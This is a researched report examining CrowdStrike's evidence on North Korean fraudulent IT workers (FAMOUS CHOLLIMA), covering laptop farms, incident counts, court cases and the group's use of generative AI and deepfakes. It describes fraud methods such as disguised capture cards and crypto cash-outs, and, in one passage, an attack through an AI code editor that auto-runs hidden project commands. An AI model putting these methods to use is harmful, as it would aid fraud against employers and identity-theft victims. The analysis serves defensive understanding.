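# CrowdStrike's tracking of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and North Korean IT workers who use generative AI

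## How the IT worker scheme operates and whom CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing its nationals in remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities, typically as software developers. The workers, many of whom live in North Korea, China or Russia, give most of their pay to the North Korean state. Governments and security companies call this the IT worker scheme. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software and investigates break-ins, tracks a group behind the scheme under the name FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. It reports that the group uses generative AI (models that produce text, code, images, audio or video) at every stage, from the résumé to the daily work. The strength of that finding depends on what the workers do at each stage and which stages CrowdStrike can observe.

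North Korea sold labour abroad long before remote jobs existed. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a joint study by the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia, traces the practice to the 1960s and 1970s, when North Koreans went to cut timber in the Soviet Far East. Others later worked in construction, textiles and restaurants in Russia, China, the Gulf and Africa. In 2017 the UN Security Council moved to end this trade. Resolution 2371 froze the number of workers, Resolution 2375 banned new work permits, and Resolution 2397 required member states to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory by 22 December 2019. Because the ban is based on nationality, workers who hide theirs can still be hired by employers who don't know they are North Korean.

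In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), the United States and partner governments warn that paying North Korean IT workers may break the law in many countries, and they link the income to North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a notice of 13 October, the state takes an estimated 85 to 90% of the revenue the workers generate.

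### From the application to the payout

A worker first needs an identity. Some forge documents, while others impersonate a real person, with or without that person's knowledge. The FBI and its partners describe an arrangement on freelancing platforms in which a proxy in a third country supplies images of an identity document, and the worker uses them to register an account and then does the jobs that come in. Anyone outside North Korea who helps in such ways is a facilitator. Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that some Americans rent out their names for quick cash and sometimes a recurring cut.

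The workers then apply for jobs in bulk. The résumés in CrowdStrike's *2024 Threat Hunting Report* (2024) typically list one prominent former employer and several lesser-known ones, with no gaps in employment. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Gerut that the workers apply for whatever openings they find online, and called the operation "high tempo, low sophistication".

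The worker can attend the interview under the false name or send someone else. Facilitators sit interviews and sometimes meet the employer in person to build trust. A newer option is the real-time deepfake, software that replaces a person's face, and sometimes voice, during a live video call. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) rates the group's use of it as very likely.

After the hire, the employer posts a laptop to the address the new employee gave. That address belongs to a facilitator, whose home or office becomes a laptop farm, where employers' laptops stay online so that workers abroad can control them. The facilitator may install a remote desktop program such as AnyDesk, or attach a small device such as TinyPilot, which relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. Either way, the employer sees a laptop connecting from a house in the expected country.

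Accounts differ on how much work the employer gets. In its early cases, CrowdStrike found insiders who did minimal work, while Gerut says workers often earn their salaries by doing real work. Both descriptions could fit the same person, since CrowdStrike thinks a worker likely holds three or four jobs at once.

The workers have to get their pay to North Korea without revealing where it is going. Many give the employer a third party's bank account, and the account's owner forwards the money abroad and keeps part as a fee. Others ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. Clifford and colleagues list several ways of turning cryptocurrency into cash: exchange accounts in local facilitators' names, which defeat identity checks; decentralised exchanges that barely check identity; and direct trades between individuals in small, staggered amounts.

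Some workers also steal data or cryptocurrency, or extort the employer. Estimates of how often they steal data differ. In its 2024 report, CrowdStrike mentioned a limited number of incidents, but according to VentureBeat's *CrowdStrike 2024 report exposes North Korea's covert workforce in U.S. tech firms*, half of the cases CrowdStrike observed involved data theft. The FBI now holds that workers almost always take data, because most must record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data theft, since a screen recording takes information out of the company but is a different act from copying a code repository to demand a ransom.

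### Matthew Knoot's laptop farm

One closed American case shows most of these steps. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, Matthew Isaac Knoot ran a laptop farm from his homes in Nashville, Tennessee, between about July 2022 and August 2023. At least four US companies believed they had hired an American, "Andrew M.", whose identity the conspirators had stolen. The companies sent Knoot laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", and he logged on and installed remote desktop programs without permission. The person using the laptops remotely was in China. When the Justice Department announced Knoot's arrest in August 2024, it said a facilitator abroad who used the name Yang Di had paid him a monthly fee.

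The companies paid more than $250,000 for the work. Most or all of it went into US tax and social security records as the income of the real Andrew M. Checking and repairing their systems afterwards cost the companies more than $500,000, roughly twice the wages. Knoot's own share was $15,100, about 6% of what the companies had paid. (In 2024 the Justice Department wrote that the workers had *each* received over $250,000. At sentencing it gave that sum for all of them together, and the later figure is the safer one.)

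The FBI searched Knoot's home on 8 August 2023. He lied to investigators and destroyed evidence, and a grand jury indicted him a year later. On 1 May 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and one year of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $15,100 in restitution and forfeit another $15,100. Neither of the department's two accounts mentions generative AI. The conspirators kept the arrangement going for about a year with a stolen identity, a house in Nashville and off-the-shelf remote desktop software.

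### How North Korea organises the workers

Knoot's case shows the American side of the scheme. To study the other side, Clifford and colleagues combined published reporting with stealer logs, the files that password-stealing malware copies from an infected computer. Some of the infected computers belonged to the IT workers.

The workers belong to units based in military and state institutions, state-owned enterprises, front companies, legitimate businesses abroad, and universities. The researchers found thirteen abbreviations for North Korean educational and computing institutions in logs and leaks. They mark eleven as containing a cell of fake IT workers, but are highly confident of what the abbreviation means in only five of those eleven. The units differ less in how they communicate. They use chat programs, mainly Slack and IP Messenger, and a proxy server run by Ryonbong, a North Korean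 entity. Around October 2022, their internal messages switched from formal Korean to English, which the researchers attribute to an order from above.

Candidates must pass a check of their own and their family's political background, and having relatives abroad disqualifies them. Those who want a particular posting pay a bribe for it. New workers receive written objectives, a list of platforms to use and reference questions about software development. The researchers infer from this material that many workers arrive with little or no direct experience of the outside world.

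In its profile *Famous Chollima*, CrowdStrike assesses that the group likely works for the Munitions Industry Department, which funds and oversees North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. Findings from the security company DTEX, reported by CyberScoop, only partly support this. DTEX found administrative lists of IT workers under a bureau of the munitions ministry, but it found others under the education department and the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main intelligence service. Either FAMOUS CHOLLIMA is only part of the workforce, or the workforce reports to more than one body and CrowdStrike's assessment fits only some of it.

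CrowdStrike's usage allows the first reading. In 2024 it wrote that some of the activity it had found "overlapped with" a larger operation that others in the industry called "DPRK IT Workers" (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation). By 2026 Gerut was describing Famous Chollima simply as CrowdStrike's term for the IT worker scheme.

### One name, two activities

CrowdStrike gives each group a two-word name. The first word identifies the group, and the second stands for a country or type of actor: Bear for Russia, Panda for China, Spider for criminals, and Chollima, a winged horse of Korean legend, for North Korea. CrowdStrike dates FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity back to at least 2018 and previously tracked it as a cluster labelled BadClone. CrowdStrike (2024) published an early description of the group, possibly the first, in its threat hunting report on 20 August 2024.

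That description already combined two activities, fraudulent employment and attacks on job seekers. In the attacks, the operators use job offers as bait, spread malicious packages for Node.js (a common system for running JavaScript), and infect developers with two programs, BeaverTail and InvisibleFerret. Security researchers call this campaign Contagious Interview because the infection typically arrives through a sham recruiter's interview or coding test. CrowdStrike's profile lists Contagious Interview as one of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's other names, and Huntress' *Threat Actor Profile* also places both activities under one name.

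Most other large security companies track the fraudulent employees and the fake recruiters under separate names. Microsoft calls the employees Jasper Sleet and has used Storm-1877 for the recruiters. Google's equivalents are UNC5267 and UNC5342. Palo Alto Networks uses Wagemole for the employees and Contagious Interview for the recruiters, while Sophos uses NICKEL TAPESTRY for the employees. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* calls the workers PurpleDelta, and the company uses PurpleBravo for the Contagious Interview cluster. CrowdStrike's list of equivalents includes all of these names, so it is a poor guide to what each one covers. The meaning of "Famous Chollima" also varies between companies. Clifford and colleagues divide the older Lazarus label into six clusters and use "Famous Chollima" for the one related to the fake IT workers.

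Some evidence connects the two activities. Clifford and colleagues list twelve internet addresses that fake IT workers used and that also appear in other companies' research on Contagious Interview. A thirteenth appears in research on the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. These addresses are exit points of VPN services, which hide a user's real location, and many people can share the same exit point. The overlap therefore suggests shared infrastructure, but it does not establish that the same people both apply for jobs and pose as recruiters.

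Gerut reports that STARDUST CHOLLIMA, which CrowdStrike tracks as a separate group, also approached job seekers with coding tests that contained malware, so posing as a recruiter does not identify FAMOUS CHOLLIMA either. CrowdStrike's *Stardust Chollima* places STARDUST CHOLLIMA under military intelligence. CrowdStrike revises the boundaries between groups when its evidence changes. In *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries*, for example, it split another North Korean group into three.

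CrowdStrike's counts of infiltrated companies concern insiders, meaning people who applied for or held jobs. But a general statement about how FAMOUS CHOLLIMA uses AI could be based on either of the two activities the name covers.

### What CrowdStrike can see

CrowdStrike's first-hand evidence comes mainly from its customers. They run its Falcon software, which collects activity data (telemetry) from their computers, accounts and cloud systems, such as which programs start, who logs in and from which address. OverWatch, a team of threat hunters, searches this data for intruders that automatic detection has missed. CrowdStrike Intelligence tracks the groups over time, and CrowdStrike Services investigates individual customers' cases, which is called incident response.

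In April 2024, CrowdStrike Services responded to the first of several cases involving remote IT staff who claimed to live in the United States and had started work in early 2023. CrowdStrike's threat hunters used one case to build a search for remote-control tools in combination with suspicious network connections, and within two days they found more than 30 other affected customers. They then compared each account's activity with what a person in that role would normally do, which exposed more false personas. CrowdStrike contacted the companies, checked its findings with them, and used the results to develop more than 20 additional search patterns.

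In CrowdStrike's figures, an incident is one case it investigated, which does not necessarily correspond to one company. CrowdStrike describes the 2024 investigation as "several incidents" that touched more than 30 firms. An interactive intrusion is one in which a human operator works inside the victim's systems and adapts to what is there, unlike an automated attack. CrowdStrike includes FAMOUS CHOLLIMA in its maps of interactive activity, although a fraudulent employee is an odd fit for the term, since the employer issued the account and expects someone to use it.

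CrowdStrike's search starts from known cases, so it is best at finding workers who behave like the ones already caught. Many of the signs it looks for also occur in honest remote work, and it can see little of what happens at companies that do not use its products. Timing matters even more for claims about AI, because telemetry from an employer's laptop begins when somebody switches the laptop on, and by then the worker has already written the résumé, altered the photograph and passed the interview. CrowdStrike can learn about those earlier stages only indirectly, from traces the worker later leaves on a company device, from the customer's memory or records, or from other organisations.

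## How many companies were infiltrated: CrowdStrike's counts, court records and revenue estimates

CrowdStrike's figures on FAMOUS CHOLLIMA come from several annual reports and one interview, which cover overlapping periods and count different things. CrowdStrike (2025) counted 304 incidents in 2024. The group's activity doubled in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) and a post summarising its Technology Threat Landscape Report (CrowdStrike, 2026) both give the group's share of attacks on technology companies.

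| Period | Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | 304 | Incidents of every kind; nearly 40% involved insiders | CrowdStrike, on the 2025 Global Threat Report |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | Over 320, up 220% | Companies infiltrated, or incidents investigated | CrowdStrike, 2025 Threat Hunting Report |
| January to December 2025 | Doubled | The group's activity as a whole | CrowdStrike, 2026 Global Threat Report |
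| March 2025 | 33 | Insider operations | Gerut, from CrowdStrike |
| March 2026 | 45 | Insider operations | Gerut, from CrowdStrike |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 47% | Share of state-backed interactive intrusions against technology companies | CrowdStrike, on the Technology Threat Landscape Report |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 44% | Share of all intrusions against technology companies, including automated ones | CrowdStrike, 2026 Threat Hunting Report |

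### Companies, incidents and growth

In the introduction to its 2025 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike wrote that the group's insiders "infiltrated over 320 companies", but eleven pages later it wrote that its threat hunters had "investigated over 320 incidents" in which operatives obtained fraudulent employment. The two statements match only if each incident involved one company and no company appeared twice. An employer that hired two North Korean developers could account for two incidents, and a single investigation of a worker with three or four jobs could involve several customers. "Incidents" is the safer reading because threat hunters can count their investigations directly.

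A rise of 220% means 3.2 times as many, so the figure for the year to June 2024 must have been about 100. It is less clear whether that figure counts only infiltrated companies. CrowdStrike's report applies the percentage to infiltrated companies, but at the press briefing Adam Meyers applied it to "Famous Chollima activity", according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike investigated 320 North Korean IT worker cases in the past year*. That phrase could also include the group's attacks on job seekers.

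The 304 incidents of 2024 include more than fraudulent employees. Nearly 40% of them, or about 120, were insider incidents, and the other 180 or so presumably came mostly from the attacks on job seekers. Comparing 304 with 320 misleadingly suggests almost no growth, because the first figure counts incidents of every kind and the second counts only insider incidents.

Even the insider figures are hard to reconcile. CrowdStrike's first remote-worker cases date from April 2024, so most of the roughly 100 in the year to June 2024 probably came to light that spring. That would leave only about 20 of 2024's insider incidents for the second half of the year. To reach 320 by the end of June 2025, CrowdStrike would then have needed about 300 in six months, or 50 a month, but it identified 33 in March 2025. It may have dated some cases by when the worker was hired, or the two reports may define insider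 activity differently. Outsiders cannot check either explanation. In the method note for its 2026 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) cites its proprietary intelligence and warns that some statistics may cover only part of the stated period.

The doubling in 2025 also applies to the group as a whole, although Gerut reported it as growth in the IT worker scheme. A chart in the CrowdStrike report shows a 109% increase in incidents, which would bring the 304 incidents of 2024 to about 635 in 2025, or 1.7 a day. When it published the report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that incidents linked to North Korea in general rose by 130%. The report also shows an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". This figure counts attacks by groups known to use AI, whether or not AI was used in a given attack, so it cannot show that AI caused the growth.

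The two March figures are the most comparable because they share a unit and a month. They show a 36% increase, far less than the 220% of the earlier period. Forty-five operations in a 31-day month is about 1.5 a day. Meyers told Gerut that he had investigated about one attack a day in 2025 and that the rate in 2026 was "closer to two", but he was referring to all North Korea-related attacks.

Even 36% is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap of 12 or more between two such months about one time in five if the underlying rate had not changed. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but one good search can expose dozens of workers at once, as it did in 2024, which makes monthly totals vary even more.

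### The group's share of attacks on technology companies

The 47% figure covers state-backed intrusions only. In its press release of 9 June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported "47% of all state-sponsored interactive intrusions against the sector". Two days later, the headline of an article by Collins (2026), *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, omitted the qualifier. Criminals were behind 65% of the interactive intrusions against technology companies, which leaves at most 35% for states. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's share of the total was therefore at most about 16%.

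CrowdStrike's wording makes the mistake easy to make. The same press release attributes more than 58% of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the sector to China. That share and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's 47% add up to more than 100%, so "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions must be different sets. CrowdStrike may leave fraudulent employees out of the "targeted" set.

For July 2025 to June 2026, CrowdStrike attributes 44% of all intrusions against technology companies to the group, up from 16% in an earlier period that shares nine of those months. If the total number of intrusions stayed steady from month to month, the group's share could have reached only about 41%, even if all its intrusions in the earlier period fell within the shared months and it carried out every intrusion against a technology company from April to June 2026. Part of the increase must therefore come from a change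 in how CrowdStrike counts. CrowdStrike says its 2026 report includes automated attacks, while earlier editions covered only interactive intrusions.

According to the sentence that contains the 44% figure, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA was also behind 55% of "all nation-state intrusions". States were behind 59% of the intrusions against technology companies, so if the 55% covered only that sector, the group's share of all intrusions there would be 32%, not 44%. The 55% therefore probably covers every sector.

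A sector's share also depends on where the jobs are, and technology companies advertise many well-paid remote positions. CrowdStrike accounts for this in its discussion of universities, where it excludes FAMOUS CHOLLIMA as "opportunistic and sector-agnostic" before calculating a criminal group's share of the remaining activity.

### Raids and indictments

American investigators count places searched, devices seized and employers named in charges. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. The FBI searched 21 of them that month, and federal agents had searched the other eight in October 2024. Agents seized about 200 computers in total.

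The figure of more than 100 American companies in the same announcement comes from an indictment in Massachusetts, not from a tally of the seized laptops. Prosecutors there alleged that a network had used the identities of more than 80 Americans between about 2021 and October 2024. They also alleged that it brought in over $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. The eight searches of October 2024 were part of this investigation, while the 21 searches of June 2025 were part of separate ones in Colorado, Missouri and Texas.

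The October 2026 announcement had a similar structure. In Operation Lonestar Roundup, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices. The Justice Department (2026) presented the operation together with an indictment in Ohio and said 14 people had been charged. The figures of about 70 companies and $3 million come from the Ohio indictment. The department did not answer when Greig (2026) asked whether that case was connected to the Texas homes, so any connection is unknown. Greig's headline, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, nevertheless attributes the money to the farms.

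The Ohio defendants include two Americans and ten people in China, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants held the jobs from 2019 through 2025 under stolen or invented identities, and that false employment records went to federal agencies in the names of more than 25 real people.

The number of employers linked to the Texas devices can only be guessed. The head of the FBI's Dallas office said that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company", according to the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026). But the 187 devices include the small boxes used for remote control, so there were fewer than 187 laptops. Some companies may have issued more than one laptop, and a farm may still hold laptops from jobs that have ended.

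Four cases include both a number of employers and a sum of money. Courts have sentenced Matthew Knoot, who ran the Nashville laptop farm, and Erick Ntekereze Prince, who used his recruiting firm to place workers and kept company laptops at his home in New York. The figures in the Massachusetts and Ohio cases are prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Period | US employers | Pay or revenue | Average per employer | Source |
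|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoot | 2022 to 2023 | 4 | Over $250,000 | $62,500 | Gerut |
| Prince and others | 2020 to 2024 | 64 | Over $943,000 | $14,700 | Gerut |
| Massachusetts indictment | 2021 to 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $50,000 | Justice Department |
| Ohio indictment | 2019 to 2025 | About 70 | About $3 million | $43,000 | Otto |

The averages differ by a factor of four, so the number of employers is a poor guide to how much money the workers brought in. According to a Georgia indictment, also part of the June 2025 announcement, North Korean developers stole cryptocurrency worth about $915,000 from only two companies, one in Atlanta and one in Serbia. Prince's group earned roughly that much in pay from 64 employers.

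These numbers cannot be added to CrowdStrike's because the same company could be counted in all three. An employer in the Ohio case might also be a CrowdStrike customer counted among the 320, and its laptop might have been in one of the Texas homes. The figures can't be ranked either, because they cover different things. According to VentureBeat, one Arizona woman's laptop farm gave North Koreans access to 300 companies. That is close to CrowdStrike's 320, but it covers everything one facilitator's network did, while CrowdStrike's figure covers what it found among its own customers in twelve months.

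### Revenue

Estimates of the scheme's total income are far larger than the amounts in the court records. Gerut cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year, and the US Treasury estimates nearly $800 million for 2024. The four cases in the table total about $9.2 million over seven years, less than 4% of the UN's lowest figure for a single year.

The estimates could still be right despite that gap, because prosecutors can charge only the networks they have found, and these cases concern American employers. An international body that monitors sanctions reported in January 2026 that the scheme had reached 40 countries. Across the four cases, the average employer paid about $39,000. At that rate, it would take about 6,400 employers to generate $250 million. The Treasury's figure would require about 2,700 workers earning $300,000 a year each, or many more on ordinary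 salaries. US agencies said in 2022 that $300,000 was the most an individual worker was known to make in a year. If the estimates are even roughly right, CrowdStrike's 320 incidents are a small part of the whole. But converting revenue into a number of companies requires knowing how many jobs each worker holds and for how long.

Wages are also separate from the digital assets that North Korean groups stole in 2025, which CrowdStrike puts at $2.02 billion. The theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for $1.46 billion of that total, and CrowdStrike attributes that theft to another group, PRESSURE CHOLLIMA.

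### How far the counts can be trusted

320 is too low as a count of all infiltrated companies, because CrowdStrike sees little beyond its own customers. It cannot be scaled up to estimate the total, because those customers are not a random sample of employers. CrowdStrike's count would also rise as it gained customers, even if the share of infiltrated companies stayed the same, and none of the figures in the first table is a rate per customer.

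Better detection has a similar effect. CrowdStrike began searching for these workers only in April 2024, so the base year for the 220% increase, July 2023 to June 2024, includes about nine months in which it was hardly looking. Some of the increase must reflect the search. In its description of an online briefing, *Defending Against Famous Chollima*, CrowdStrike promises to show "how our hunting capabilities have advanced". The March comparison is less affected because both months came after the searches began, and it shows much slower growth.

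The briefing is also marketing, since CrowdStrike sells protection against the group whose growth it measures. The company chooses which figures to publish and in which unit. Its commercial interest is a reason to prefer the narrower description when it gives two, though it doesn't make the figures false.

Court records are the best evidence against the suspicion that CrowdStrike has exaggerated the threat. The FBI searched Knoot's home eight months before CrowdStrike took on its first remote-worker case. Prosecutors have documented the scheme with employers' payments, seized laptops and guilty pleas. They have also found individual networks that reached 60 or more employers, so several hundred incidents a year across CrowdStrike's customers is plausible. The cases offer little support for the growth rates, because the number of raids depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to them.

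The newest raids are also less independent of CrowdStrike than the early cases. CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 13 October that it had worked with the FBI to disrupt several laptop farms. Otto quotes its assessment that taking down a farm will probably have "a limited impact", mostly near the farm's location. Meyers was more hopeful, telling him that each seized laptop and exposed facilitator raises North Korea's costs. Both can be true if the added cost is small, and the Massachusetts case suggests that it may be. Six American facilitators there received at least $696,000 of more than $5 million, or about 14%, leaving most of the money available to pay replacements.

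CrowdStrike's counts cannot show whether the raids work. The company identified more insider operations in March 2026 than a year earlier, despite the searches of June 2025, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the searches. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. CrowdStrike told Otto that since May 2026 the workers have been disguising their equipment, for example by making a video capture card appear to be an ordinary webcam. If such disguises succeed, CrowdStrike could find fewer workers even if more companies hire them.

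## What CrowdStrike's investigations show about generative AI in applications, interviews and daily work

In its counts, CrowdStrike does not separate workers who used generative AI from those who did not. Its evidence of AI use is descriptive, and most of it is on two pages of the 2025 Threat Hunting Report. There, CrowdStrike combines traces its investigators found, inferences from those traces, and findings published by Google, OpenAI and Okta, a company that sells login software. The table sorts the main claims by origin and quotes the words CrowdStrike used to express its confidence.

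| Stage | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Email addresses of the workers' aliases appear in a leaked user database from an AI photo editor | Observed |
| Applications | Workers altered photographs with the editor | Inferred ("plausibly") |
| Applications | Workers used AI to write résumés and cover letters, research openings and build tools for tracking applications | Cited from Google and OpenAI |
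| Interviews | Workers searched for, downloaded and paid for face-swapping software | Observed |
| Interviews | Workers hid their faces behind real-time deepfakes | Inferred ("very likely") |
| Interviews | A deepfake lets one person interview for the same job under several identities | Inferred ("plausibly") |
| Interviews | Workers used language models for coding tests and interview questions | Cited from OpenAI |
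| Daily work | Workers drafted and translated emails with AI and had chatbots answer messages | Observed |
| Daily work | Workers wrote code with AI assistants | Stated without a source |
| Daily work | One worker holds three or four jobs at once | Inferred ("likely") |
| Daily work | Workers managed several jobs through AI-enhanced chat applications | Cited from Okta |

### Applications

CrowdStrike's software cannot record job applications, and the company's only evidence about them comes from the photo editor's leaked database. The leak covered 20 million users, according to the headline of the Bitdefender article that CrowdStrike cites. Somebody must have registered with the aliases' addresses, so the match is good evidence that the workers had accounts but weak evidence of what they did with them. A photo editor can put a new face on an identity document, but it can also tidy the background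 of an ordinary portrait. CrowdStrike describes no altered image, so the qualifier "plausibly" is fair.

CrowdStrike's evidence about the résumés comes entirely from Google and OpenAI, which can see what people type into their models. Yet CrowdStrike writes in the report's introduction, without attribution, that the workers use generative AI "to create attractive résumés". The claim may well be right, but anyone who reads only the introduction will think CrowdStrike observed this itself.

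### Interviews

CrowdStrike's most concrete evidence concerns deepfakes. While investigating customers' cases, it found that operatives had searched for terms related to real-time face swapping and for help with AI webcam problems. They had also downloaded a face-swapping program from the code-sharing site GitHub and paid for a premium subscription through PayPal. It seems reasonable to call their use of such software "very likely", because people rarely pay for software or try to fix it unless they mean to use it.

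Still, CrowdStrike does not describe an interview in which anyone saw a swapped face, and it does not say how many operatives left such traces. Investigators in these cases mostly examine employer-issued computers, which workers get only after passing that employer's interview. If the traces came from such laptops, the worker wanted the software for interviews elsewhere or for video meetings in the job they already had.

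In the body of the report, CrowdStrike's own investigators found the searches, the download and the payment, but the introduction describes the workers as "reportedly" using deepfakes, as if CrowdStrike knew of this only from others. The public summary by CrowdStrike (2025) repeats "reportedly". So the report's opening pages understate what CrowdStrike knew first-hand about deepfakes, while overstating what it knew about résumés.

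### Daily work

CrowdStrike can see much more once a worker is using a monitored laptop. In incidents it has investigated, operatives used generative AI to draft and translate work emails, and used chatbots to reply to instant messages and emails. CrowdStrike observed this directly but, again, gives no number.

CrowdStrike's evidence on coding is less clear. It gives Microsoft Copilot and VSCodium as examples of AI code assistants, but VSCodium is a code editor. Users can add AI assistants to it, so finding it on a laptop does not establish that the laptop's user writes code with AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists an AI coding assistant among the group's means of evading detection and keeping jobs, presumably because an employer has little reason to investigate a developer who delivers acceptable code.

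CrowdStrike concedes that an average employee may use AI in much the same way. But it argues that these workers depend on it more, because they are not fluent in English and likely hold several jobs, and concludes that they "require GenAI to complete their work". The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The workers switched to English in their internal messages around October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of them could evidently already get by in written English, perhaps with older translation software.

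### How AI could raise the workers' output

AI most obviously helps these workers with language. A developer who codes well but writes poor English may be rejected because of a cover letter or arouse suspicion in the first week of chat messages. Translation and drafting tools remove much of that risk, but they help less in a live conversation, where a pause before each answer can give the worker away.

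A deepfake could let one skilled person try for the same job several times under different identities. If each interview had an independent one-in-ten chance of leading to an offer, three attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one offer. The real gain would be smaller, since the same person brings the same skills and accent to every attempt. The person would also need a new face only when the same employer or recruiter would see them again, because interviewers at different companies don't normally share information about candidates. For a worker who has stolen a real person's identity, a deepfake may be more useful for matching the photograph on that person's documents.

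AI can also reduce the hours that each job takes. If it cuts those hours by a quarter, a worker who could manage three jobs can manage four. A chatbot can answer routine messages from colleagues at one company while the worker is busy at another.

CrowdStrike measured none of these effects. It does not report what share of its incidents involved AI, how often applications succeeded, or how many jobs each worker held before and after the tools became available. Yet it writes in its list of findings that insiders infiltrated companies "by leveraging GenAI at every stage", which presents AI as the means of entry. The equivalent sentence in the public summary begins with "CrowdStrike observed", which suggests that the company observed the AI use as well as the infiltrations.

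The workers can also get the same results without AI. According to an updated FBI advisory that Otto describes, they pay Americans to appear in interviews and take drug tests, and some hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work. A paid stand-in serves the same purpose as a deepfake, and a freelancer can save a worker more time than a coding assistant. The scheme also predates current AI tools, since the Ohio indictment covers jobs from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI may have made the scheme larger or cheaper, but CrowdStrike's evidence cannot separate AI's effect from that of hired helpers.

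### Fake companies and attacks through AI coding tools

CrowdStrike said in its 2026 Threat Hunting Report that the group had created entire fake companies, with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems, to support its insiders. The report covers this finding in one sentence. It does not name any of the companies, say how many there were or explain how CrowdStrike's analysts recognised the websites as AI-generated.

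It also doesn't explain what the companies were for. A fake company with a website and a working email address could pose as a lesser-known employer on a worker's résumé and confirm the worker's job history. AI would make such a company easier to set up by helping to write and design the website, but opening an email or GitHub account doesn't require AI.

In June 2026, CrowdStrike also reported that the group used American front companies and "AI-enhanced personas" to get remote jobs at technology firms. These may or may not be the same companies. A front company needs a registration and a bank account to sign contracts and receive payments, and a facilitator is more useful than a language model for getting those.

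In the 2026 report's other case, the group targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies in January and February 2026 through a code editor built around AI. The operators prepared software projects that looked genuine, hosted most of them on GitHub and sent at least one through Telegram. When a developer opened a project, the editor automatically ran the project's hidden commands, which gave the operators access to the company's systems. CrowdStrike ranks the campaign among the most sophisticated compromises of the AI software supply chain.

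This case adds little to the evidence that the group *uses* AI. The attack relied on the editor automatically running a project's commands, and CrowdStrike does not report that a model wrote the hidden code. The campaign also resembles the group's fake-recruiter attacks more than its fraudulent employment, so it provides no evidence about how workers get hired.

### Disguised devices

Since May 2026, the workers have used a newer method that needs no AI. They disguise a video capture card as a webcam by falsifying the codes that accessories use to identify themselves to a computer. Otto also reports that CrowdStrike found they had reused the same disguised device across several jobs.

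A capture card feeds video from another source into a computer. Attached to an employer's laptop in an American house, it could show colleagues a live picture of a worker who is actually in China. The company's software would list only a webcam, which would not seem odd on a remote employee's laptop. The disguise works the same way whether the picture is real or face-swapped. Reusing a device saves money but increases the workers' risk of detection, because CrowdStrike could look for the same unusual device at several customers.

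### The "most GenAI-proficient" adversary

In 2025, CrowdStrike called FAMOUS CHOLLIMA "the most GenAI-proficient adversary". To support that ranking, it would need to define proficiency, apply the definition to the more than 265 groups it was tracking, and account for how much of each group's activity it can see. A fraudulent employee may spend months on a monitored laptop, leaving behind searches, downloads and messages. An intruder who writes a phishing email with AI does so on a private computer, and CrowdStrike sees only the email. CrowdStrike would therefore find more AI use among fraudulent employees even if every group used AI equally, and that difference alone could produce the ranking.

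CrowdStrike gives examples of groups using AI but doesn't compare them systematically. It thinks the Iranian group CHARMING KITTEN has likely adopted AI for phishing, based on the structure of its messages and other companies' reports. The criminal group RENAISSANCE SPIDER evidently pasted a chatbot's whole reply into a Ukrainian-language lure, including the chatbot's introduction to the translation. Of the three groups, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA appears to use AI for the widest range of tasks.

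FAMOUS CHOLLIMA uses AI for a wide range of tasks, but much of its known use requires little technical skill because it involves products that any office worker could use. Other groups have built AI into their attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that the Russian group FANCY BEAR had deployed malware that uses a language model to automate reconnaissance and collect documents. It also reported that the criminal group PUNK SPIDER had used AI-generated scripts to steal passwords faster and erase evidence. The 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in the same announcement covers all such groups, so it doesn't measure FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity in particular.

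CrowdStrike made a similar claim in 2026, writing that the group had "demonstrated the most advanced AI usage" and giving the fake companies as the reason. The claim appears in a passage on how attackers obtain tools and other resources, which compares the companies with AI-written commands and scripts. There is no agreed scale for deciding whether a fake company is more advanced than a program that steals passwords. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* repeats the ranking, but it summarizes CrowdStrike's report and so adds no independent support.

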